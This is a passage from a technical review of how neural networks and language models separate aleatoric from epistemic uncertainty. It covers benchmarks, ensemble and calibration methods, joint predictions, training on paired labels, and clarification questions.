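| | Entropy split | Noisy class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flipout, with a prior | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Dropping single weights | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The entropy split did somewhat better than 0.5, and the noisy scores did worse. The noisy scores did poorly partly because of how Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had converted them into entropies. Their method computes the epistemic figure by adding noise of the epistemic size to the average class scores and taking the entropy of the resulting probabilities. For a fair coin about which the network has no epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic noise is zero and the two scores are equal, so the probabilities are 1/2 each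 and the "epistemic" entropy is 1 bit, even though all of the uncertainty is due to chance.

The entropy split had a different weakness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew. This is probably because networks trained on very few images make confident predictions that contradict each other, so the average entropy of the individual networks starts too low. An ensemble trained on the much larger ImageNet showed the same pattern. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate when the data shrank and only about 0.02 when the labels got noisier. Its aleatoric estimate followed the noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with the error rate also had a magnitude of 0.95 when the data shrank.

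These correlations don't show how large the changes were, so a slight but steady drift scores as badly as a big one. Shuffling labels also produces noise that is easy to model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for flipping labels at random, because a few lines of hand-written code could model such noise perfectly. Real ambiguity varies from image to image. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the averages they report cannot show whether the estimates are right for any single image.

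The results also depended on the networks' initial weights. Three networks that started from the same pretrained weights scored 0.545 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The pretrained networks' epistemic estimates were tiny, presumably because networks that start from the same weights differ less in their predictions. Agreement among fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may therefore be weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

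### How closely the estimates move together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the two estimates image by image. They tested nineteen methods, twelve of which produce a distribution that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. They concluded that no existing method separates the two in practice.

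Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a network should therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. De Jong and colleagues objected to using correlation as the test, since good estimates of two correlated quantities must also correlate.

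Later measurements support that objection, at least for CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about fifty people had labelled each image, and took the spread of those labels as the true probabilities. They could then calculate both the noise and the *regret*, which is the excess loss that DEUP is meant to predict, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two. A correlation of 0.93 between estimates on such images is therefore much weaker evidence of failure than it first appeared. There is no comparable figure for ImageNet.

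Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, generated the outcomes themselves so that they could calculate the correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, produced outcomes using a random function and random noise, and worked out which functions remained plausible given the training data. Combining the datasets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two ways of selecting training examples gave 312 regression tasks, on which they tested 17 methods.

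The true noise and the spread of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. An ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true quantities. The correlation was 0.50 for dropout, 0.57 for an evidential network and 1.00 for a method based on decision trees, whose two estimates ranked the inputs identically. However, the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

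### Ambiguous labels and unfamiliar inputs

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each kind of estimate on its own task. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the scores with how much human labellers disagreed about each image. Almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46, so no method stood out. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether the scores could distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from artificially corrupted ones.

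The *Mahalanobis method*, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class, performed best on the corrupted photographs. However, it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same type and strength, and its lead vanished when the corruptions became stronger. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement. The score's correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15, but the pair is less useful than this suggests because the Mahalanobis score did not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary images.

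Within the entropy split, the aleatoric part is often better than the epistemic part for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando cite this result from the appendix of Mucsányi and colleagues and from two later studies in a second paper titled *Position* (2026), on joint distributions. The result contradicts Kendall and Gal's claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. It would be expected if each network's predictions become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if five networks all spread their probability evenly over ten classes, the aleatoric uncertainty is 3.32 bits and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

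Aldomà and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also point out that the epistemic term for $M$ networks cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 2.32 bits for five. This limit probably matters little in practice, because reaching it would require each network to assign all its probability to a different class.

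Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a poor test of epistemic estimates. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested which could pick out reds. The two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates in their main benchmark gave a random red wine a higher epistemic estimate than a random white one 98% of the time, but measuring the distance from the training data worked equally well. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, those two methods fell to about 54%, close to guessing, and an ensemble came first with 67%. The ranking therefore depended on how the new inputs differed from the training data.

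### Ignorance that appears as noise

If networks all predict similar, spread-out probabilities where their predictions should differ, the entropy formula counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. This seems to get worse in large networks. Fellaji and Pennerath found in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) that the epistemic estimates of Bayesian networks collapsed in large models and sometimes when there was little training data, although in theory they should be higher in both cases. An estimate that is near zero on a small dataset can also rise as data are added, which would mislead anyone using it to decide whether to collect more.

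*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that the members of an ensemble of wide networks agree because each network behaves like an average of many smaller models, and the averaging has already removed most of the disagreement. Suppose small models give the positive class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. The total uncertainty is then 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are epistemic. If each member of an ensemble instead averages 100 of these models, its prediction is typically within 0.04 of 0.5. The total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls to about 0.005 bits. As a fix, the paper proposes extracting smaller models from inside a large network and measuring their disagreement.

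Networks can also share an error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Position*, the paper on epistemic uncertainty estimation, demonstrate this with the curve

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4.$$

Between $x=0$ and $x=0.1$, the curve goes through about six full waves, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. Beyond $x=0.1$, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. A network that fits a flat line through the six waves has an average squared error of about 1/2 there. If it also predicts a variance, it learns a standard deviation of about 0.7, at least seventy times the true value. If every network in the ensemble fits the same flat line, the ensemble's disagreement is zero.

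Jiménez and colleagues' ensemble failed in this way. On the left, where its predictions were badly wrong, its aleatoric estimate was much too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low. Nix and Weigend's laser network had the same problem. It arises even when the network can represent the true curve, because the penalties that prevent overfitting also smooth out real waves in the curve.

Jiménez and colleagues describe a second gap. The members of an ensemble usually share one training set, so their disagreement reflects the starting weights and the order of the examples, but not how much the result would change with a different sample of data. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets from the curve and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of ten. Every other method they tested also captured less variation than the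 200 networks, including ensembles whose members train on random resamples.

They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on what a model doesn't know. This caution is sensible, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. Gal's and Young's results show that dropout and ensembles can also give estimates that are far too high.

The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues confirms that shared error is a general problem. They define epistemic uncertainty as the squared distance between the network's prediction and the true function, averaged over all functions that the data leave plausible. This equals the variance of the plausible values plus the squared distance from their average to the prediction. If the plausible values at some input average 10 with a variance of 1, and the network predicts 13, its epistemic uncertainty is $1+9=10$. Every method's estimates followed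 the variance more closely than the sum, so they tended to miss the squared distance, which is 9 in this example.

The rank correlation between the estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, and the two worst were an evidential network and a version of DEUP. These results cover regression on tabular data with small networks, so they may not apply to image classifiers. But the ranking of the methods barely changed between families of functions, so the Gaussian processes did not rank highest only because some of the functions suited them.

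To fix this, Wizgall and colleagues constrained the network's features, as DUQ and DDU do. The constraint raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 or 0.11 for four methods that take their estimate from a single network's features. It made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

### Calibrating the two together

Another repair accepts that both estimates may be the wrong size and adjusts them after training. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, divides a classifier's class scores by a constant, which makes all its predictions more confident or all of them less confident. That does not help an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on strange ones. *JUCAL* uses two constants instead. If $f_m$ holds the class scores from network $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over the $M$ networks, the adjusted prediction is

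$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_2$ scales the disagreement between the networks without changing their average score, and $c_1$ then acts as an ordinary temperature on each network. The algorithm tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out data.

Suppose two networks classify messages as spam. On a familiar message, both give "spam" a score 2 higher than "not spam". On a strange one, the leads are 3 and 1. With $c_1=0.8$ and $c_2=3$, the leads become 2.5 and 2.5 for the familiar message, and 6.25 and −1.25 for the strange one:

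| Probability of spam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar message | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Strange message | 0.84 | 0.61 |

No single temperature could make the first prediction more confident and the second less so.

The main tests in *JUCAL* used ensembles of five or fifty language models, each with 17 to 770 million parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify texts. The tests covered six tasks, each with a full and a 10% training set. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15%. It also reduced, by up to 20%, the average number of labels that a prediction must list to include the right one 99% of the time. On most tasks, five models with JUCAL did better than fifty with temperature scaling and needed about a tenth of the computation to run. Fitting JUCAL's constants took a few minutes on CPUs, whereas fine-tuning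 the models had taken 3,800 hours on GPUs.

Applying one temperature to each network before averaging, with no second constant, also shortened the lists and improved the ranking of inputs, so some of this gain does not come from treating the two uncertainties separately. The loss and the length of the lists depend only on the final prediction, so they cannot show that either uncertainty estimate is correct. Comparing the training sets gives more direct evidence. The epistemic estimate was lower on the full dataset than on the 10% version for all six tasks with fifty models, and for five of the six with five models. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend.

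JUCAL cannot correct an error that all the networks share, because multiplying zero disagreement by any constant leaves it at zero. It also needs held-out data with some inputs on which the networks disagree, because other inputs do little to determine $c_2$. The tests used fairly large held-out sets. A related method, CLEAR, applies two constants to regression.

### When separate estimates help

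Total uncertainty is in theory the right score for deciding which answers a system should withhold as least reliable, and it has been hard to improve on in practice. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods were about as good at predicting errors as an ordinary network's own probabilities. Evidential methods predicted errors better but classified fewer images correctly, and their advantage disappeared when methods were compared at similar accuracy.

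As with the two coins, separate estimates should matter when the system can refer a case to someone who knows more. Suppose the expected squared error is 0.22 for one patient's diagnosis, of which 0.16 is noise and 0.06 is ignorance. For another patient it is 0.25, all of it noise. A clinic that wants to avoid wrong answers should withhold the second diagnosis, but a clinic with access to an expert who knows the true probabilities should refer the first patient. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a system has to limit both its total loss and its regret, the best rule is to reject inputs for which

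$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{noise}+\lambda\times\text{regret}$$

is high, for some $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the rule uses total uncertainty, and at 1 it uses only ignorance.

They then tested fourteen methods on ten image datasets with several human labels per image. On most of the datasets, the total loss and the regret put the images in nearly the same order, so a single score was almost as good as two, and these datasets could not be used to test whether separating them helps. The orders clearly differed on two datasets, where the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate. The remaining gap to the ideal was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.28 on the other, on a scale where random rejection scores 1. On current evidence, using two estimates is justified in theory, but the available estimates are too inaccurate for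 it to help much.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* reports favourable results. Its text classifiers had higher epistemic uncertainty when they were wrong, and their aleatoric uncertainty followed human disagreement when the training data recorded it. People could also use the two estimates to find different parts of the model's reasoning to correct. But the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. This is odd because a classifier should make more mistakes on ambiguous texts.

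In active learning, the results vary with the data. In tests by Depeweg and colleagues, the epistemic term did better where the amount of noise varied, but in the 2017 test on handwritten digits total uncertainty did about as well. Paplhám and colleagues gave the learner the true regret for each image, which no real system could know. On most of their datasets, using it to choose which images to label worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Standard scores, including the plain entropy of the prediction, generally did better. An image can have a high regret because it is unlike any other, and its label then teaches the network little about the rest.

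BALD is designed to select informative labels, so that result doesn't count against it. But the result does mean that a method can be good at choosing labels and bad at measuring the excess error on a given input, or the reverse. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked the fourteen methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they chose labels, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on most of the other datasets. In the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library that implements many of these methods, a different method also performed best on each task.

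## Predicting several answers at once, from networks to language models, 2021 to 2026

The methods compared above estimate epistemic uncertainty from a model's internals, either the spread of its weights or the position of its features. Another approach needs only the model's predictions, as long as the model predicts more than one outcome at a time.

A coin known to be fair gives two heads in a row with probability 1/4. If every bias is equally plausible, the probability of two heads is

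$$\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta=\tfrac13,$$

although each toss alone still has probability 1/2. A first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, and it raises the probability of a second to 2/3. The *covariance* of the tosses is the probability of two heads minus what it would be if the tosses were independent:

$$P(\text{HH})-P(\text{H})^2=\mathrm{E}[\theta^2]-(\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2=\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

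For the untossed coin this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the epistemic term in the variance split. The same equation explained why identical backup parts tend to fail together.

| Coin | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Untossed, uniform prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

### Why decisions need joint predictions

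Researchers call a prediction of one outcome *marginal* and a prediction of several outcomes together *joint*. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example in which marginal predictions lead to a bad choice. A service recommends two of four films and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of viewer, with these probabilities of enjoying each film:

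| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best averages, but any viewer has a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to succeed as a pair, because anyone who dislikes one enjoys the other.

Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on several outcomes. Acting on an approximate joint prediction instead of the exact Bayesian one then lowers the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. If $d$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1.

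The difference grows when decisions follow one another. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that has either two heads or two tails. A player who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. Over 100 tosses, this gives about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 for the fair coin alone. The marginal predictions are 1/2 for both coins, so they give no reason to start with the unknown one.

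Osband and colleagues then measured how well neural networks make joint predictions. They used randomly drawn networks to generate simple two-class problems and trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples. The scores are divergences from the true probabilities, so lower is better:

| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
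| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout and ordinary ensembles predicted ten labels jointly hardly better than a single network, which treats the labels as independent. Ensembles improved when each member included a *prior function*, a random network that training does not change, so the members' predictions still differ where there are no data. The Monte Carlo method performed best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

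In a separate task with 1,000 possible actions, the methods with lower errors when predicting ten labels together made much better decisions, while the error on one label did not correlate significantly with performance. The networks that generated the data resembled the ones being tested, which makes a good prior easier to choose, but the results for joint predictions held up when Osband and colleagues changed the size and type of the generating networks.

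Large ensembles are expensive, so in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues propose a cheaper source of varied predictions, the *epinet*. This small network takes the features of a larger one together with a random vector $z$, and adjusts the larger network's class scores. To predict several labels, the method averages over $z$:

$$\hat P(y_1,\ldots,y_\tau)=\int\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat p(y_t\mid x_t,z)\,P(dz).$$

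All the labels share the same $z$, so they can depend on each other. An epinet can train on ordinary data with one label per input, but its joint predictions then depend on a prior function that the engineer chooses. Osband and colleagues prove that the method approaches exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise and a matching prior.

On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a trained network barely changed the network's marginal predictions. The combined model's joint predictions were far better than those of a 100-network ensemble, although it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similar advantage on data unlike the training images.

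The way these tests choose images may have favoured the epinet. Random photographs are usually unrelated, so their labels are a weak test of joint predictions. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore introduces *dyadic sampling*, which draws two inputs and repeats them. But ImageNet has only one label per photograph, so a repeated photograph always has the same label. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and is tested on five copies of a photograph. The joint probability it gives the five correct labels is $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, if it treats its uncertainty as noise, and 0.6 if it treats it as ignorance. A network can therefore score well by treating all uncertainty as ignorance, even for photographs whose labels people would disagree on.

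### Training on pairs of answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses a medical example to show why one label per input is not enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a network cannot tell a large group of X-rays apart and gives each a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second. Fisher's replicated plots allowed a similar separation.

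Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train networks on such pairs. The network predicts one answer, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If it already has the right probabilities, seeing an answer should not change them. Let $p(y)$ be the probability it gives to answer $y$, and $p(y\mid y)$ the probability of $y$ after seeing $y$ once. The estimated epistemic variance is

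$$V=p(y)\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big],$$

which for the untossed coin is $\tfrac12(\tfrac23-\tfrac12)=\tfrac1{12}$.

This estimate is correct on average if the network is *calibrated* on pairs, meaning that among inputs with the same prediction, each pair of answers occurs as often as predicted. $V$ then equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities for those inputs. The proof requires no assumptions about how the labels arise, so it also covers errors from a model class that is too simple. However, the resulting confidence intervals are rather wide. The 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.045 if $V$ is 0.0001, and plus or minus 0.45 if $V$ is 0.01.

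Pairs can also reveal the error of a network that is not calibrated. Suppose 80% of doctors would recommend a cast for a scan, but the network predicts 55%. As with the heart patient, the average squared error against one answer is 0.2225, of which 0.16 is noise. With two independent doctors, one can multiply the two errors together instead of squaring one of them. The average product is

$$(0.80-0.55)^2=0.0625,$$

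which is the network's own squared error, because the noise in the two answers is independent. Johnson and colleagues use such products from held-out pairs to correct the variance estimates. For two-class problems, this gives valid confidence intervals even if the original network is badly calibrated. The guarantee is for a stated proportion of inputs, not for any particular one.

They tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs with about fifty human labels each. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's average estimate of its squared error with the actual value, summed over classes:

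| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, constrained features | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 on the harder images while its actual error nearly tripled. The networks trained on pairs gave estimates much closer to their actual error. The rival methods received the same labels, but as separate examples, so the advantage did not come from extra labels. However, these were all familiar kinds of images, and calibration on them does not guarantee good estimates on unfamiliar ones.

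Johnson and colleagues also trained a language model with 19 million parameters to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with varied true statements. The model may give a statement a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because many other statements about the digit are also true. They distinguish the two cases with the ratio $p(y)/p(y\mid y)$.

Suppose 30% of true answers correctly name a digit in the form "That is the number 7". If the model has learned the digit, it assigns this statement a probability of 0.3 both before and after it is shown the same statement in another answer, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 1. If the model assigns equal probability to all ten digits, the statement's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.3. The ratio is then 0.1, which is also the chance that the statement is true. For a calibrated model, 1 minus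 the average ratio is an upper limit on the rate of statements that the true source would never make.

For the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements usually stayed within this limit. Filtering by the ratio worked at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement between sampled answers. But calibration was imperfect. Some ratios exceeded 1, which should be impossible, and a few malformed statements had ratios of around 10,000.

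In another test, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch was unsafe, but could see the patch itself only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by the ratio made the model reject possibly unsafe shortcuts and go around the lake.

### More than two labels

A joint prediction of two answers determines the variance of the unknown probability, but not its whole distribution. If a coin's bias is either 0.21 or 0.79, with equal probability, the chances for the first two tosses are the same as for a coin with a uniform prior. The mutual information is 0.26 bits for the two-value prior and 0.28 for the uniform one. The predictions first differ at four tosses, and only slightly, with the probability of four heads being 0.194 for the two-value prior and 0.200 for the uniform one.

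Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define *higher-order calibration*, which concerns the whole distribution. A model is higher-order calibrated if each second-order prediction it makes matches how the true probabilities vary across all the inputs that receive that prediction. For the X-rays, the prediction should put all its weight on 1/2 if every scan is ambiguous, and half on 0 and half on 1 if every scan is clear.

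The aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise across the group, and the epistemic estimate measures how much the true probabilities differ within it. Like Johnson and colleagues' result, this requires no assumptions about how labels arise. Epistemic uncertainty here is the model's failure to distinguish inputs that really differ.

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so Ahdritz and colleagues use $k$ independent labels per input. Their simplest method takes an existing classifier, groups inputs with similar predictions, and records the proportions of labels for each input in a calibration set. The collection of these proportions within a group becomes the prediction for that group. Two labels per input are enough to estimate the noise as variance, but estimating it as entropy generally requires more. With two classes and 100 labels per input, a prediction that perfectly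 matches the distribution of observed labels is guaranteed to have an average error of at most 0.05 in each class's probability.

Their formula gives the worst-case number of inputs needed per group to match the distribution of observed labels to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With two classes and two labels per input, that number is about 1,000. With ten classes, it is about 8,200 for two labels per input and 13 million for ten. In practice, the method worked with much less data.

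Ahdritz and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 images that have many human labels, calibrated a network on half of them and tested it on the other half. They divided the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly close crops or views from unusual angles that people still recognised easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

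However, the guarantee covers only averages over each group. A model that put all images into one group and predicted the full range of human disagreement would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give a clear photograph and a blurred one the same estimates. The groups must therefore also be small enough to be informative.

Repeated labels are also unavailable for some problems. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. Several doctors can predict it, but their answers measure how much doctors disagree rather than how random the disease is. If the doctors all share a mistaken belief, their labels will agree and both uncertainty estimates may be close to zero.

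### Joint distributions over inputs and labels

In *Position*, the 2026 paper by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, "joint distribution" means something else: the distribution of one input together with its label. It is the product

$$p(x,y\mid D)=p(x\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,D).$$

The first factor describes how typical the input is of the training data. The second is the usual predictive distribution, which treats the input as given. Aldomà and colleagues use the term *domain uncertainty* for doubt about whether the input is typical, and argue that it belongs alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

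They tested the idea on their mixture of photographs and house numbers by removing the most uncertain images and measuring accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results. The probability of the predicted class worked better, and multiplying it by the true input density worked best. But no deployed system has access to the true density, so the best result shows only what a perfect estimate could achieve.

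Aldomà and colleagues discuss this objection themselves. Even generative models built to estimate density sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Density also depends on the scale used to describe the input, as Fisher pointed out about uniform priors.

They also acknowledge that a single joint score hides the source of the uncertainty. A common but ambiguous input with a density of 0.02 and a class probability of 0.5 gets the same score, 0.01, as a rarer but clear input with a density of 0.01 and a class probability of 1. They mention using density as a filter before the classifier. That would avoid the problem by keeping the two numbers separate.

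### One question with many right answers

A language model can word the same answer in different ways, so the entropy of its output strings can overstate its uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The answer is Paris" 20% of the time. The entropy of these strings is 1.49 bits, although they all mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so here it is zero. But a high semantic entropy can mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has several right answers, as "Name a city in France" does.

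In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) find that most research on language models measures total uncertainty and uses it to accept or reject answers. One example is a procedure by Yadkori and colleagues that limits the rate of false answers by declining some questions. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori and colleagues (2024) also try to isolate the epistemic part through *iterative prompting*, which involves asking a question, inserting the model's answer into the prompt as one possible answer, and asking again.

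Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 1/2. If these probabilities stay the same whichever answer appears in the prompt, the answers are independent and their mutual information is zero. If putting either answer in the prompt raises its probability to 0.9, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Yadkori and colleagues prove that, if correct answers to the same question are independent of each other, the mutual information is a lower bound on how far the model's distribution is from the truth. Their method did about as well as semantic entropy on questions with one answer, and better when the test mixed in questions with many answers.

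The method resembles Johnson and colleagues' but does not require a model trained on independent pairs. This makes it easier to use but harder to interpret, because a language model may repeat text from its prompt even when it has learned the right answer. The lower bound can also be zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer regardless of the prompt.

Another method uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz and four colleagues looked at places in a text where a small model was unsure of the next word. If a much larger model was confident there, they treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the small model's internal activations as input, to predict where this would happen. The probes were accurate and also worked on types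 of text they had not been trained on. This is evidence that the activations contain information about the source of uncertainty. But if neither model has learned a fact, the small model's uncertainty about it would be labelled aleatoric.

### Asking for clarification

Sometimes the missing information is what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) that generates possible clarifications $c$ of a question $x$ and answers each version. It then calculates

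$$H(Y\mid x)-\mathrm{E}_c\big[H(Y\mid x,c)\big],$$

the average fall in entropy from knowing which clarification is right. Suppose a user asks "Who won the final?" without naming the sport. If there are two likely sports and the model has learned both winners, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. If the sport is clear but the model is split between two possible winners, clarification leaves the full bit. A question to the user would help in the first case, and a search in the second. Hou and colleagues found that this difference detected ambiguous questions better than total entropy did.

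The formula is the mutual information term of the entropy split, with clarifications in place of model parameters. That term usually measures epistemic uncertainty, but Hou and colleagues call the result aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, while Hou and colleagues propose reducing it by asking the user.

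They also criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Choi, which simulates what users might mean but then measures the total entropy of the answers. That entropy is 1 bit in both cases above, so it can't show whether asking a clarifying question would help. Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) instead choose the question whose answer should lower the entropy most, which applies Lindley's measure of an experiment to a conversation.

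Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. The experiment might be training on more data, asking the user, searching for a document or trying a different prompt. The same uncertainty can then be epistemic for an assistant with a search tool and aleatoric for one without.

Kirchhof and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar cases. Adding a column to a table of data gives the model a new kind of input, so the aleatoric uncertainty is expected to change. But a chatbot's input is always a string of text, and a follow-up question only changes the string. Kirchhof and colleagues advise naming the source of uncertainty, drawing on Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources in language tasks, which mix reducible and irreducible factors.

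For the question about the final, both proposals lead to the same action, because the fall in entropy shows whether to ask, whatever one calls it. Estimating that fall is harder, because the methods usually rely on a language model to generate the possible clarifications. If the model misses the reading the user intended, all the clarified versions may give the same answer, and the estimate will be zero even though one question to the user would have revealed the mistake.
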